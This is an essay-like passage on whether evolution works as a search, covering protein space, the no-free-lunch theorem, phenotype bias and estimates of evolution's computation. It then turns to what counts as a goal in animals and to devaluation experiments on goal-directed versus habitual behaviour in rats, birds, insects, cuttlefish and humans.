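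A lineage can also get stuck, like the simple hill-climbing program Häggström describes, which always moves to its best neighbour and so may end on a modest hill even when there is a mountain further away. Mutations that change the genotype but not the phenotype offer a way round some of these dead ends. A *neutral network* is a set of genotypes that produce the same phenotype and are connected by single mutations. A population can drift through such a network without losing fitness, and as it drifts, different phenotypes come within reach of a single mutation.

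RNA, a chain molecule related to DNA, shows how much difference this makes. RNA folds back on itself, and a computer can predict from the sequence which parts will pair up. Schaper and Louis (2014) used these folded shapes as phenotypes in *The Arrival of the Frequent*. For chains of 20 units, they counted about 1.1 × 10¹² sequences but only 11,219 shapes, so on average about a hundred million sequences fold into each shape. A single sequence has 60 neighbours, so one mutation can give it at most 60 other shapes. But the largest network of one common shape borders more than 8,000 shapes, just over three quarters of the total.

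### Is the space really so large?

Dryden and colleagues think that 10¹³⁰ greatly overstates the problem, partly because it counts differences that hardly matter. Many amino acids in a protein can change without much effect, and folding may depend mainly on whether each one attracts or repels water. Some proteins also consist of units only about 50 amino acids long, and perhaps only the positions at the surface need to be specified.

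| What has to be specified | Number of sequences | Within the high estimate (4 × 10⁴³)? | Within the low estimate (4 × 10²¹)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 positions, 20 amino acids | 10¹³⁰ | No | No |
| 50 positions, 20 amino acids | 10⁶⁵ | No | No |
| 33 positions, 20 amino acids | 9 × 10⁴² | Yes | No |
| 100 positions, 2 classes | 10³⁰ | Yes | No |
| 33 positions, 2 classes | 10¹⁰ | Yes | Yes |

They conclude that life may well have explored all of the protein space that matters, and that organisms would end up with similar proteins if evolution ran again. Their numbers support a weaker conclusion. Under the low estimate, life could have covered the space only if it is simplified as drastically as possible, and the high estimate assumes that every gene in every bacterium changes completely each year. A coarse pattern might also be enough for a protein to fold but not to do a particular job.

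*A Strategy for Combinatorial Cavity Design in De Novo Proteins* describes experiments in which researchers designed new proteins by fixing the pattern of water-attracting and water-repelling positions and varying which amino acids filled them. The resulting proteins were stable and well folded, and some catalysed reactions. This favours the view that much of a sequence is interchangeable. But according to the same paper, life has sampled only a minuscule fraction of the possibilities, because new proteins arise by mutation from old ones and so stay near a limited number of ancestors. If the sequences life has tried are clustered in this way, their total number is a poor guide to how much of the space they cover.

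Evolution could try every possible protein and still leave most possible organisms untried. A nervous system depends on thousands of genes and on when and where each is active, and these can be combined in far more ways than life has tried by any estimate. Dryden and colleagues make it easier to believe that evolution could find useful proteins, but their argument gives much less reason to think that it would find the same animals, with the same goals, a second time.

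### The no-free-lunch theorem

On some landscapes no method of search helps, and Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved a result that people have used to argue that evolution should fail. Suppose that the search space X and the set of possible scores Y are both finite, and that a function f gives each candidate in X a score in Y. A search algorithm looks at candidates one at a time. It can use all the scores so far to choose where to look next, but it never looks at the same candidate twice. After m looks, we judge it by some measure Φ of the scores it has found, such as the highest. For any two algorithms A and B, the *no-free-lunch theorem* is then

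Σ E(Φ | f, m, A) = Σ E(Φ | f, m, B)

where E stands for the expected value and both sums run over every possible function f from X to Y. Averaged over all the ways of assigning scores to candidates, every algorithm does equally well, and that includes picking candidates at random.

For example, if three candidates can each score 0 or 1, there are eight ways to assign the scores. An algorithm that checks two candidates will find a 1 in six of the eight. Using the first score to choose the second candidate works no better than always checking the same two, because the first score gives no information about the others.

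William Dembski, a proponent of intelligent design, argued from the theorem that natural selection cannot do better than blind search unless a designer has fitted the landscape to it. Häggström replied that giving every function equal weight amounts to drawing each genotype's fitness independently of the others. A genotype one mutation away from a healthy one would then be no more likely to be healthy than a random string of DNA. But human babies are born with dozens of new mutations and are usually healthy. The theorem is correct, but it averages over landscapes unlike those of real organisms, so it gives no reason to doubt that selection can produce complex animals.

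Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, stresses that showing the landscapes are not a uniform mixture is not enough to justify any particular algorithm, so it doesn't follow that selection must work well on real landscapes. An algorithm's overall performance is the sum of its performance on each landscape, weighted by how probable that landscape is. The algorithm therefore has to suit the landscapes that actually occur. Mutation and selection suit landscapes on which similar genotypes tend to have similar fitness and small improvements lead to larger ones. According to *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017), evolution is almost certainly exploiting some structure of this kind.

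Much of this structure comes from chemistry, since replacing an amino acid with a similar one often changes a protein only slightly. This answers Dembski as far as biology is concerned, but it doesn't explain why chemistry is as it is. The equality between algorithms also has exceptions, such as the "free lunches" Wolpert mentions in co-evolution, where candidates face one another instead of a fixed test, as predators and prey do. The structure of ordinary landscapes is enough to make the case for evolution without this exception.

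### Why simple and common forms turn up first

Evolution reaches some forms much more easily than others, for reasons that may have nothing to do with fitness. Martin and colleagues explain this with a monkey that types computer programs at random. A 21-character program can print "01" five hundred times, producing 1,000 characters of output. On a keyboard with M keys, the monkey has a 1/M²¹ chance of typing that program, but only a 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰ chance of typing the output directly. Outputs with a simple pattern are therefore far more likely than outputs without one.

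Genomes are a little like programs, because development turns their instructions into an organism. If a form needs few instructions, the rest of the genome can vary without affecting it, so more genotypes produce it and random mutation finds it more often. Johnston, Dingle and colleagues (2022), in *Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution*, give an upper limit on the probability P that a random genotype produces a particular phenotype:

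P ≤ 2^(−aK − b)

Here K approximates the length of the shortest description of the phenotype, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. The limit falls exponentially as K grows. Because it is only an upper limit, some simple phenotypes may also be rare.

Johnston and colleagues tested the idea with simulated square tiles that stick together at their edges. A genome specified which edges stick to which, and selection favoured shapes made of exactly 16 tiles. There are 13,079,255 such shapes, all with the same fitness. The 17 most symmetrical make up about a millionth of these, yet accounted for about 30 per cent of the shapes that took over the population. Selection explains why the shapes had 16 tiles but not why so many were symmetrical, since symmetry brought no advantage.

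Natural molecules show a similar pattern. In a database of protein complexes, those with six units are much more symmetrical than possible six-unit complexes in general. For RNA chains of 30 units, Johnston and colleagues compared how often each shape appears in a database of natural RNA with how often random sequences fold into it, and found a correlation of 0.71. For chains of 126 units, Martin and colleagues report that the 68 broad shapes in a database of functional RNA are all among the 96 that random sequences produce most often, out of about 10¹² possible shapes. For chains of only 20 units, about ten billion times as many sequences fold into the most common shape as into the rarest, according to *Phenotype Bias Determines How Natural RNA Structures Occupy the Morphospace*.

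Differences of this size affect what selection has to choose from. When a population is large and varied, Schaper and Louis calculate the median wait for a new shape, in generations, as

T = ln 2 / (N L μ φ)

where N is the population size, L the length of the sequence, μ the mutation rate per position, and φ the share of mutations from the present shape that produce the new one. A shape with a thousandth of the φ takes a thousand times as long to appear. In their simulations of chains of 20 units, the commonest shapes appeared after about a thousand generations. After two billion generations, more than 42 per cent of the shapes within reach had still not appeared, and Schaper and Louis estimate that finding all of them would take over 10¹³.

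Schaper and Louis then let two shapes compete to replace a third. Both were fitter than the original, but mutations produced one about 45 times as often as the other. The common shape was much more likely to take over, even when the rare one was much fitter, because it appeared earlier and more often. Schaper and Louis write that "the fittest may never arrive", which builds on a remark by Hugo de Vries, an early geneticist, that natural selection may explain the survival of the fittest but not its arrival.

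Selection still matters. A random RNA sequence is unlikely to do anything useful, and Martin and colleagues point out that each functional RNA in nature will have spread through selection. The evidence for the bias also comes mostly from molecules and computer models. Martin and colleagues found the same bias in Dawkins's "biomorphs", but these are branching figures that a computer draws from nine genes, not animals. Johnston and colleagues expect the bias to be weak for traits that many genes affect, which probably include much of animal behaviour. Even so, a goal may have spread because it was easy for evolution to reach and good enough, so we can't infer from its existence that it was the best goal an animal of that kind could have had.

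### How much searching evolution did

One way to measure the search is by the information that selection adds. If selection leaves half of the candidates, it adds one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In 1961 the geneticist Motoo Kimura estimated a typical rate of about 0.29 bits per generation, which is what selection adds if it removes about 18 per cent of the candidates (2^−0.29 ≈ 0.82). At one generation a year, that rate adds up to roughly a hundred million bits since the Cambrian period began some 500 million years ago. The human genome can hold about six billion bits, at two per base pair, so if Kimura was right, selection could have specified only about 2 per cent of that amount since then.

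However, the rate depends heavily on the model. The physicist David MacKay argued in 2003 that sex greatly increases it, using a model in which fitness is the number of correct positions in the genome. In this model, a population gains about one correct position per generation without sex, but with sex it can gain up to about the square root of the genome's length, or 10,000 positions for a genome of 100 million. This is because shuffling the parents' genes produces offspring that differ widely in how many positions they have right. MacKay counted correct positions and Kimura counted how far selection narrows the possibilities, so their figures measure slightly different things. There is no agreed speed limit in bits that would show whether evolution had enough time to produce a given kind of animal.

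Another measure is computation. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation all nervous systems had performed since they first evolved. She multiplied about 10¹⁶ seconds by about 10²¹ animals alive at a time and about 10⁴ operations per second for each animal, which gives about 10⁴¹ operations. She wanted a high-end guess at the computation it might take to train an AI with human abilities, assuming developers would have to repeat something like evolution's search.

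Nuño Sempere argued in 2022 that the estimate is too low because it counts the animals' neurons but not their bodies or the food, weather and rivals around them, which a simulation would also need to compute. Eliezer Yudkowsky had argued in 2021 that we can learn little about AI from the estimate in any case, because engineers don't work as evolution did and need not use as much computation. Both criticisms seem right, and they concern different uses of the figure. Even as a count of neural activity, it is very uncertain. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012 that simulating a billion years of nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ operations per second, or about 10³⁸ to 10⁵¹ in total. The range is this wide because it is unclear how much of a neuron's detail matters.

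### Observers only see searches that succeeded

Shulman and Bostrom's more important point was that we can't simply infer from evolution's success on Earth that such a search usually succeeds. Intelligent animals might evolve on one in ten planets with life, or on only one in 10³⁰, in a universe large enough to contain some anyway. In both cases, everyone who looks into the history of their own planet will find that evolution produced intelligent animals there, because otherwise nobody would be there to look. This is an *observation selection effect*. Because Earth may have been extraordinarily lucky, we also can't assume that 10⁴¹ operations, or whatever the true number is, would usually be enough.

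How much this weakens the evidence depends on how we should reason from our own existence. Shulman and Bostrom considered two views, and philosophers have not settled which is right. Under the self-indication assumption, our existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which there are more observers, and so to think that intelligence evolves easily. Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were random members of the observers who exist. Our existence then gives little reason to think that intelligence evolves easily rather than with difficulty, provided that both hypotheses predict some observers.

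Some evidence is less affected by the problem. Human observers couldn't exist unless the human lineage succeeded, but they could exist without clever octopuses or crows. The presence of goal pursuit and problem-solving in such distant branches is therefore evidence that these abilities are not flukes, at least once animals with simple nervous systems exist. It is only weak evidence about earlier steps that all these branches share, such as the origin of complex cells.

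The timing of evolution on Earth also provides limited evidence about how unlikely intelligence was to evolve. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter considered a planet that stays habitable for a time T and on which intelligence requires n steps, each so unlikely that it would normally take much longer than T. On the rare planets where all the steps happen in time, they occur on average T/(n + 1) apart, and the same average time remains after the last step. If Earth is habitable for about five and a half billion years in total and has about one billion left, that would suggest four or five such steps. But the expected gaps are the same whether a step would normally take a hundred billion years or a hundred billion billion, so in this model the timing gives a hint of the number of steps but almost no information about how unlikely each one was.

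### Whether adaptation is a search at all

Some researchers think "search" is the wrong word for adaptation. In a 2024 paper on machine learning, Abel and colleagues argued that learning is better understood as adaptation than as a search that ends when it finds a solution. Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, use biology to develop this contrast. Organisms only have to be good enough to survive and reproduce, not the best possible, which the economist Herbert Simon called *satisficing*. Different ways of life also have no common ranking. Grass and grasshoppers both do well in their own way, and neither is a better answer to the same problem. And because organisms alter their surroundings, the problem changes as they evolve.

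Hamidi and Deacon still call adaptation a search, but an open-ended one without an objective. They distinguish improvement within one way of life from the spread of life into new ones. Computer scientists have written programs that search this way. Some reward candidates for being new, and others keep any candidate that meets a minimum standard, without measuring its distance from a target.

This is a good reply, though the idea of a minimum standard fits an empty habitat better than a crowded one. Where food is short, a viable type will still disappear if its rivals leave more offspring. Some variants also survive by chance, without passing any test, as Hamidi and Deacon acknowledge.

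The objection is stronger against some conclusions people draw from the metaphor. A nematode succeeds by surviving and reproducing, so it is a mistake to ask how long evolution took to find intelligence as though earlier animals were failed attempts. Cotra's 10⁴¹ operations are an estimate of what all those nervous systems did while they kept animals alive, and intelligent animals are only one of the results. An animal's goals have competed only with the alternatives that happened to arise among its ancestors, in the places where those ancestors lived, although the metaphor suggests that they have beaten every alternative.

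## What counts as a goal, and which animals have one

Whether selection explains an animal's goals depends partly on what counts as having one. Okasha (2022) points out in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that biologists attribute goals in three separate debates and mean something different by "goal" in each.

Evolutionary biologists often treat an organism as if it were pursuing an end. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist may say that they want the queen's offspring to survive instead. Okasha thinks this is not literally true, because a bee's nervous system is too simple and its egg-eating too rigid. The biologist means that selection favoured egg-eating because of its effect on which young survived. The survival of the queen's offspring is an *as-if goal*, an end that we attribute to an organism because its traits look designed for it, whether or not anything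 in the organism aims at it.

Mid-twentieth-century biologists and philosophers were interested in the fact that many living things reach the same result despite interference. A *system goal* is a state that a system reaches from many starting points and returns to after disturbance. The human body, for example, keeps its blood at about 90 per cent water whether a person has drunk a lot or a little. The kidneys can help maintain that level without containing any representation of it.

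By "goal", researchers who study animal minds usually mean a *represented goal*, an outcome that the animal represents, values and acts to bring about. Someone who walks to the kitchen for cheese has a represented goal, and will probably turn back if told that the cheese is mouldy.

As-if goals help biologists guess what a trait is for, but they can mislead. Veit (2021), in *Agential thinking*, defines this way of thinking as modelling something as making a choice to achieve a goal. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith called it a trap, and Daniel Dennett replied that Godfrey-Smith's book contained no examples of biologists falling into it. Bourrat and Barron (2026), in *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization*, give two examples. Biologists once believed that a worker bee's role was to serve the queen, and so overlooked how workers collectively control her. In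 the 1960s, some also explained behaviour as being for the good of the species, without asking whether selection among individuals would allow it.

### Plasticity, persistence and programs

In 1977 the philosopher Ernest Nagel tried to define goal-directed systems by how they behave. They show *plasticity*, meaning they can reach the goal by different routes and from different starting points, and *persistence*, meaning they adjust internally to stay on course when something disturbs them.

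A marble in a bowl appears to do both. It comes to rest at the bottom wherever we release it, and it rolls back if we push it. Nagel did not want to count the marble as goal-directed, so he added a further condition, which Okasha calls somewhat obscure. Roughly, the disturbance and the correction must be able to vary independently. A person's water loss and the kidneys' response meet this condition, because diseased kidneys can fail to respond when the person loses water. The marble does not meet it, because pushing the marble up the side of the bowl determines the force that brings it back.

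The main objection to Nagel's account is that behaviour alone doesn't determine what the goal is. If a salmon swims towards the stream where it hatched and the stream has dried up, the salmon never arrives, but the stream was still its goal. A Pacific salmon that does arrive also reaches shallow water and soon dies, and we can't tell from its movements alone which of these outcomes was its goal.

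Mayr instead counted any process as goal-directed if an evolved program guides it to an endpoint, and he thought a migrating bird carries such a program. The program exists before the process starts, so the future does not have to cause the present, and a salmon can have a program for reaching a stream that no longer exists. Nagel objected that the knee reflex is also programmed but does not seem to have a goal. The more serious objection is that genomes do not work like programs. Genes respond throughout life to signals from inside and outside the cell, so it is hard to maintain that instructions in the DNA start the process and specify its end.

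Okasha suggests keeping Mayr's idea that something inside the organism specifies the end, but replacing the program with a representation, which need not be conscious. An animal could compare the represented state with its actual state and act to reduce the difference. Some animal behaviour works this way, but it is less clear what in a tadpole would represent a frog. If we find no shared mechanism, he thinks we should accept that tadpoles, salmon and kidneys may have little in common except that people see purpose in all of them. From an early age, people tend to see purpose where there is none. "System goal" is still a useful description of what something does, but it doesn't explain how it does it.

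### From a marble to a human

| Case | As-if goal | System goal | Represented goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marble in a bowl | None | The bottom of the bowl, if plasticity and persistence are enough | None |
| Bacterium in a nutrient gradient | Finding food | A higher concentration of certain chemicals | No good evidence |
| Plankton changing depth | Probably avoiding predators | Constant light | No good evidence |
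| Digger wasp with prey | Feeding her young | A stocked burrow | Unsettled |
| Rat pressing a lever | Getting energy | Getting the food | The food, at least early in training |
| Human saving for a pension | Unclear, because pensions are recent | Often none, because people give up or change their minds | Income in old age |

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs and now and then tumbles, which turns it in a random direction. It compares the concentration of certain chemicals with the concentration a few seconds earlier and tumbles less often when it is rising, so it drifts towards higher concentrations from almost any starting point. But in 1969 the microbiologist Julius Adler reported that *E. coli* also swims towards chemicals that resemble its food but that it cannot use. This suggests that it responds to the chemical rather than to its value as food. Bourrat and Barron note that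 researchers disagree about whether a bacterium represents its surroundings at all. Even if its brief memory represents a past concentration, that is not an outcome that it acts to bring about.

The philosopher Larry Wright used plankton in 1973 to argue that a behaviour's goal can differ from its function. Some freshwater plankton change depth during the day. Experiments with artificial light show that they move to keep the light around them fairly constant, so Wright took this to be their goal. He thought the function was to keep their oxygen supply steady. Okasha points out that the benefit is more likely to be avoiding predators, but agrees that the goal and the function differ. The plankton respond to the light, and selection favoured this response because of something else that varies with the light.

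The digger wasp *Sphex* is less rigid than its reputation suggests. She paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to inspect. The French entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre moved the cricket a short distance away while the wasp was inside. She dragged it back to the entrance and inspected the burrow again, about forty times in a row. Dennett and others later made her a standard example of an animal that seems intelligent until someone interferes. But Fabre also described wasps from another colony that gave up the inspection after two or three interruptions and took the cricket straight in. In 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer traced the history of the story and found that retellings usually left this out, and that later observers had obtained mixed results. Repeating the inspection may also be useful, because something could have entered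 the burrow while the wasp was fetching the cricket.

Humans are a difficult case because their goal-directed behavior often lacks plasticity or persistence. Okasha points out that people may pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, and that when one method fails they sometimes try another and sometimes give up. Saving for a pension is goal-directed because the saver has later income in mind, even if she stops after a year.

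### Relocating a gene, an organ or an animal

Some biologists now describe cells and tissues, as well as animals, as agents with goals. To narrow this list, Bourrat and Barron propose imagining that a candidate is isolated and moved elsewhere within its normal environment, then asking whether it could maintain itself and reproduce. If it could do so only when someone put it back in a particular place in a larger system, any goal probably belongs to the larger system.

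A human gene fails this test. The cell copies a gene only as part of a longer stretch of DNA that includes a starting point for copying, so a gene on its own would remain uncopied or break down. Most organs and tissues also fail, because a surgeon has to connect them to a blood supply. Many cells can survive elsewhere in the body, and some can divide there. Animals usually pass, and so do whole colonies of social insects. Beekeepers, for example, routinely move hives. Some mobile stretches of DNA, called autonomous retrotransposons, also pass if we take the cell as their environment, because they carry instructions for the proteins that copy them into other parts of the genome.

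The test's result depends on what we count as the normal environment, and Bourrat and Barron admit that this choice is partly arbitrary. A worker honeybee cut off from her colony soon dies, but one released in a nearby field will fly home, so whether she passes depends on whether her environment includes the hive. The test concerns only survival and reproduction, and it picks out candidates for having goals without showing that they represent anything. It mainly helps us avoid taking figures of speech literally. For example, we can say that the heart is for pumping blood without thinking that it is trying to do something.

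### Goal structure and unity of purpose

An animal can have several goals at once. A cheetah's goal over the next minute may be to catch prey, while its goal over the next few years is to produce offspring. An animal's *goal structure* is what it values, how it ranks and trades off these things, and how it links means to ends. A rat may value both sugar and safety, put safety first when it smells a cat, and value a lever only for the sugar it brings. Another rat may value the same things but have a different goal structure because it accepts more danger for sugar.

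Okasha says an agent must have *unity of purpose*. A person's goals must roughly cohere, and her actions must tend to further them, or we can no longer say what she is trying to do. For an organism to have as-if goals, its traits must likewise have evolved because they all contribute to one end, its fitness. Organisms usually come close to meeting this condition because they have evolved ways of suppressing conflict among their genes.

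A single as-if goal does not always account for all of an animal's traits and behavior. In the fruit fly *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, some males carry an X chromosome whose genes prevent them from producing sperm with a Y chromosome. These males have far fewer working sperm, but the X chromosome benefits because every remaining sperm carries it. Ants infected by a certain liver fluke climb to the tip of a blade of grass each evening and clamp on with their jaws, making a sheep more likely to swallow both ant and fluke. No single as-if goal covers both the ant's foraging and its climbing.

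An animal can be unified in this evolutionary sense without having a unified mind. A healthy rat's traits may all have evolved because they raised its fitness, yet the rat can still hesitate between food and a place to hide. The biologists Robert Trivers and David Haig have suggested that conflict between genes from the mother and the father causes conflict within the human mind, but Okasha takes no position on this.

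### Testing for a represented goal

A rat that presses a lever for sugar may want the sugar and know that pressing brings it. Or past rewards may have strengthened a link between seeing the lever and pressing it, so that the rat now presses without anticipating anything. Edward Thorndike gave this second kind of explanation in 1898 for cats he had shut in boxes that opened when they pulled a string or pressed a lever. The cats escaped faster with practice, but he saw no sign that they understood why the action worked.

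The psychologist Edward Tolman thought that animals expect particular outcomes. Blaisdell (2017), in *Cognitive Dimension of Operant Learning*, describes an experiment from Tolman's laboratory in which rats ran a maze nine times and found bran mash at the end. On the tenth run they found sunflower seed, which they liked less. On the eleventh they ran more slowly than before, and more slowly than rats that had only ever found sunflower seed. This suggests that they had expected mash and were disappointed, but the seed was also a new consequence of running and might have altered the habit directly. To rule this out, an experimenter has to change the value of the reward without letting the animal learn anything new about the action.

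Adams and Dickinson did this in 1981, in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*. Hungry rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. Nelson (2006), in *Behavioural and Neurochemical Analysis of Stimulus-Response Habits in Rats*, reports that they earned 50 pellets at one press each and another 50 at an average of nine presses each, about 500 presses in all. The experimenters then gave some of the rats pellets away from the lever, together with injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. Other rats received the pellets and the injections at separate times. After several pairings, the first group ate fewer pellets. All the rats then returned to the lever, but pressing it no longer produced anything. The rats that had come to dislike the pellets pressed less than the others from the start.

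Withholding the pellets is essential to the test. If they still arrived, even a rat acting purely from habit would press less, because each press would now have an unpleasant result. *Stimulus control of habits* describes rats that pressed as much as untreated rats while no pellets came, but less once the pellets returned.

Illness might also make a rat less keen on anything associated with the experiment. In 1985 Ruth Colwill and Robert Rescorla controlled for this by teaching each rat two actions, pressing a lever and pulling a chain. One earned sugar solution and the other earned food pellets. The researchers then paired one of the rewards with illness. When the rats could choose between the actions, they cut back only on the one that had earned that reward. Later experimenters got the same selective result by letting rats eat one of two foods freely for an hour before the test. These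 results are hard to explain unless the rats knew which action earned which reward.

Anthony Dickinson counts an action as goal-directed only if it depends on both the current value of its outcome, which devaluation tests, and knowledge that the action causes the outcome. Researchers test for this knowledge by changing the link between action and outcome. In a 1998 experiment that Nelson describes, rats pressed two levers for food pellets. Dickinson and his colleagues then began delivering sugar solution as well, at random times about every 30 seconds. Both levers still earned pellets, but pressing one of them delayed the sugar. Rats that had previously earned 120 pellets on each lever learned to press that lever less than the other.

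Okasha thinks this part of Dickinson's definition is too strict. He argues that an animal could act on something like a belief and something like a desire without being able to learn new causal links between its actions and their results. He would accept behaviour as goal-directed if it is so flexible and complex that no other explanation is feasible. This may well be a better account of what a represented goal is, but it leaves much more to the observer's judgement. For example, the jumping spider *Portia* takes detours to reach its prey and loses sight of it on the way, as if it had planned the route, but experiments found that it follows a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view.

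### How a rat learns that a food is bad

The devaluation test doesn't show how a food's new value comes to affect the action. *Effects of Outcome Devaluation on the Performance of a Heterogeneous Instrumental Chain* (Balleine, Paredes-Olay and Dickinson, 2005) reviews evidence that rats have to taste the food again before they work less for it. In earlier experiments, rats that had been ill once after drinking sugar solution later pressed less for it only if they had tasted it again and found it unpleasant. Rescorla, however, found that rats cut back without tasting the food again.

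Balleine and colleagues thought the answer might depend on how close the action is to the food. They trained 16 thirsty rats to press a lever and then pull a chain, or the reverse, to get a drink. In one session the drink was sugar solution. Half the rats received lithium chloride, which causes illness, straight afterwards. The other half received it six hours later, too late to connect the illness with the sugar. The next day, with no drink available, the rats that had received it straight away performed the second action less often than the others, but the first just as often. In another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after being ill then performed the first action less often as well.

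If this is right, the rat has to learn the value that guides the more distant action from experience, because that value does not come directly from the state of its body. The same seems to hold for hunger. In one experiment, rats learned to press for an unfamiliar food when they were full. Making them hungry did not change how much they pressed until they had eaten that food while hungry. So a rat can need food more without putting a higher value on a particular food.

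### How actions become habits

In 1982 Christopher Adams compared rats that had earned 100 pellets, at one press each, with rats that had earned 500. He then paired the pellets with illness and tested the rats without pellets. The 100-pellet rats pressed less than untreated rats with the same training, but the 500-pellet rats pressed about as much as their untreated counterparts. When the pellets returned, the 500-pellet rats also pressed less, so they had learned to dislike the pellets, even though this dislike had not affected their pressing in the earlier test. The same happened in the experiment with the delaying lever, where rats that had earned 360 pellets on each lever went on pressing both.

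Nelson reports several results that complicate the idea that repetition produces habits. Some of Adams's rats pressed the lever about 500 times for only 100 pellets, and they remained sensitive to devaluation if they did so over two days but not over ten. Others became insensitive after receiving hundreds of free pellets while the lever was out of reach, although they had earned few pellets by pressing.

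Whether rats remain sensitive to devaluation also depends on how reward is tied to pressing. Pressing faster brings more pellets when each pellet requires a certain number of presses, but it makes little difference when a pellet only becomes available after a certain time. In 1983 Dickinson and two colleagues gave rats two sessions of one arrangement or the other, with 30 pellets in each session. Only the rats rewarded by number of presses remained sensitive to devaluation. Tests on further groups showed that neither the chance that a press would produce a pellet nor the time between pellets explained the difference.

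*A Theory of Actions and Habits* (2019) develops the proposal that goal-directed control depends on noticing that reward rises and falls with one's own activity. A rat that presses a lever steadily for days rarely finds out what happens when it stops, while one that has several actions and rewards to choose from keeps finding out. This may be why Colwill and Rescorla's rats stayed sensitive to the reward's value even after long training. In a 1988 experiment, their rats became more sensitive.

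Later work gives even less support to a simple rule about the amount of practice. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that 44 rats that pressed a lever for alcohol were sensitive to devaluation after 50 training sessions and still sensitive after at least 100, although individuals differed. The 13 rats in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation* were sensitive after one session but became insensitive within a few more. Their lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial, and its arrival seems to have become a strong cue for pressing. *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* describes learning that starts out insensitive to devaluation.

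A rat acting from habit can still have the knowledge it needs to pursue a goal. When experimenters temporarily switched off the infralimbic cortex, a small region of the frontal cortex, heavily trained rats became sensitive to devaluation again. Damage to the outer part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, keeps lever pressing goal-directed despite long training, while damage to the neighbouring inner part makes it habitual. So when we compare species, a failed devaluation test shows only that the outcome's value wasn't guiding that action at that time, not that the animal has no represented goals.

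### Birds, primates and other animals

Some philosophers have tried to settle which animals have represented goals without experiments. Donald Davidson argued in 1982 that nothing without language can have beliefs or desires. Okasha gives such arguments little weight, because human brains resemble those of many other animals and share an origin with them. At the other extreme, some biologists say that plants have intelligence and single cells have knowledge, mainly because they adjust to their surroundings, but the example of the bacterium shows that such adjustment may require very little.

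Some of the best evidence from animals other than rats comes from rhesus monkeys. In 1997 Ludise Málková, David Gaffan and Elisabeth Murray taught monkeys which object in each of 60 pairs hid food, with half the objects hiding one kind of food and half another. When the monkeys had eaten their fill of one kind, they tended to choose objects that hid the other. They might have done this by linking objects with foods, without representing what their reaching achieved. In 2013 Sarah Rhodes and Murray therefore used two actions, tapping and holding, each of which earned a different food. Normal monkeys turned away from the action that had earned the food they were full of, much as Colwill and Rescorla's rats had done.

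In a 1999 study, Nicola Clayton and Dickinson let western scrub jays hide two foods in different places, then fed them one of the two before letting them recover what they had hidden. The jays searched mainly where they had hidden the other food. They clearly remembered where each food was and acted on what they wanted at the time, but they may have gone to a place they associated with the food without knowing that searching would produce it. Scrub jays also delay hiding food while other birds are watching, and choose places that others can't see. Clayton, Nathan Emery and Dickinson argued in 2006 that only beliefs and desires can explain all this behavior.

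The piping plover is a weaker case. When a predator comes near its young, it acts as if its wing is broken, and it adjusts the display closely to the predator's position and movement. Carolyn Ristau argued that the plover must want to lead the predator away. But we would also expect such close adjustment from a good inherited rule, as *Portia*'s detours show, and it is hard to make leading the predator away less valuable to a plover and see whether the display stops.

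Goldfish have behaved differently from Tolman's rats. In a 1967 experiment, Gerald Lowes and M. E. Bitterman trained goldfish with a large reward of worms and then switched them to a small one. The fish did not slow down. This fits Thorndike's idea that a reward strengthens a response without becoming part of what the animal expects. But the result is poor evidence that fish lack represented goals. The experiment tested only a change in the amount of reward, in one of more than 30,000 species of fish, and rats that act from habit would probably fail a comparable test too.

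In 2019, Makoto Mizunami and colleagues found a pattern in crickets similar to the one in Adams's rats. Thirsty crickets learned that a certain smell went with water. After a little training, they stopped responding to the smell once they had drunk their fill, but after longer training they responded even when full. Their response therefore depended at first on the current value of the water. However, the water followed the smell whatever the crickets did, so the experiment could not show whether they knew that an action of theirs would produce it.

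In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues let bumblebees watch another bee move a ball to a marked spot, where it received sugar water. The bee they watched always moved the farthest of three balls, because the experimenters had fixed the other two in place. When the observers had their turn, all three balls could move, and the bees usually chose the nearest. This suggests that they had learned what result to produce and did not merely copy the movement. The experiment did not test whether they would have stopped if the sugar water had lost its value to them.

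Cuttlefish can hold back from food now when better food is available later. Pauline Billard and colleagues reported in 2020 that cuttlefish ate fewer crabs during the day when shrimp, which they prefer, arrived every evening than when the shrimp came unpredictably. In 2021 Alexandra Schnell and colleagues found that cuttlefish would pass up an immediate piece of prawn and wait, in some cases for about two minutes, for live shrimp. In both studies the cuttlefish could have been representing the coming shrimp, but they might also have learned from repeated experience when holding back gets them better food. It would help to separate these explanations if researchers made the shrimp unpleasant and then checked whether the cuttlefish took the crabs before meeting shrimp in the usual setting again.

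### The search for habits in humans

Nobody doubts that people have represented goals. Researchers have found it harder to show experimentally that practice turns people's actions into habits, although everyday life seems full of examples. Nelson quotes a diary-study participant who, on the way to fetch the car, stopped in the back porch to put on boots and a gardening jacket.

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty first demonstrated this in 2009. People pressed buttons for sweets or corn snacks, either for one day or for three, and then ate one of the two foods until they no longer enjoyed it. Those who had trained for one day then pressed less for that food, while those who had trained for three days kept pressing, much like Adams's 500-pellet rats.

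Others have struggled to repeat this. In 2018, Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported five failed attempts to produce habits through long training, including two that followed the original experiment. Four laboratories then ran a joint study, with the methods and analysis fixed in advance. In 2022, Eva Pool and colleagues reported that they had found no overall effect of the amount of training. In a further analysis, less stressed people seemed to act more from habit with practice, while more stressed people already acted from habit after moderate training. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs an independent test.

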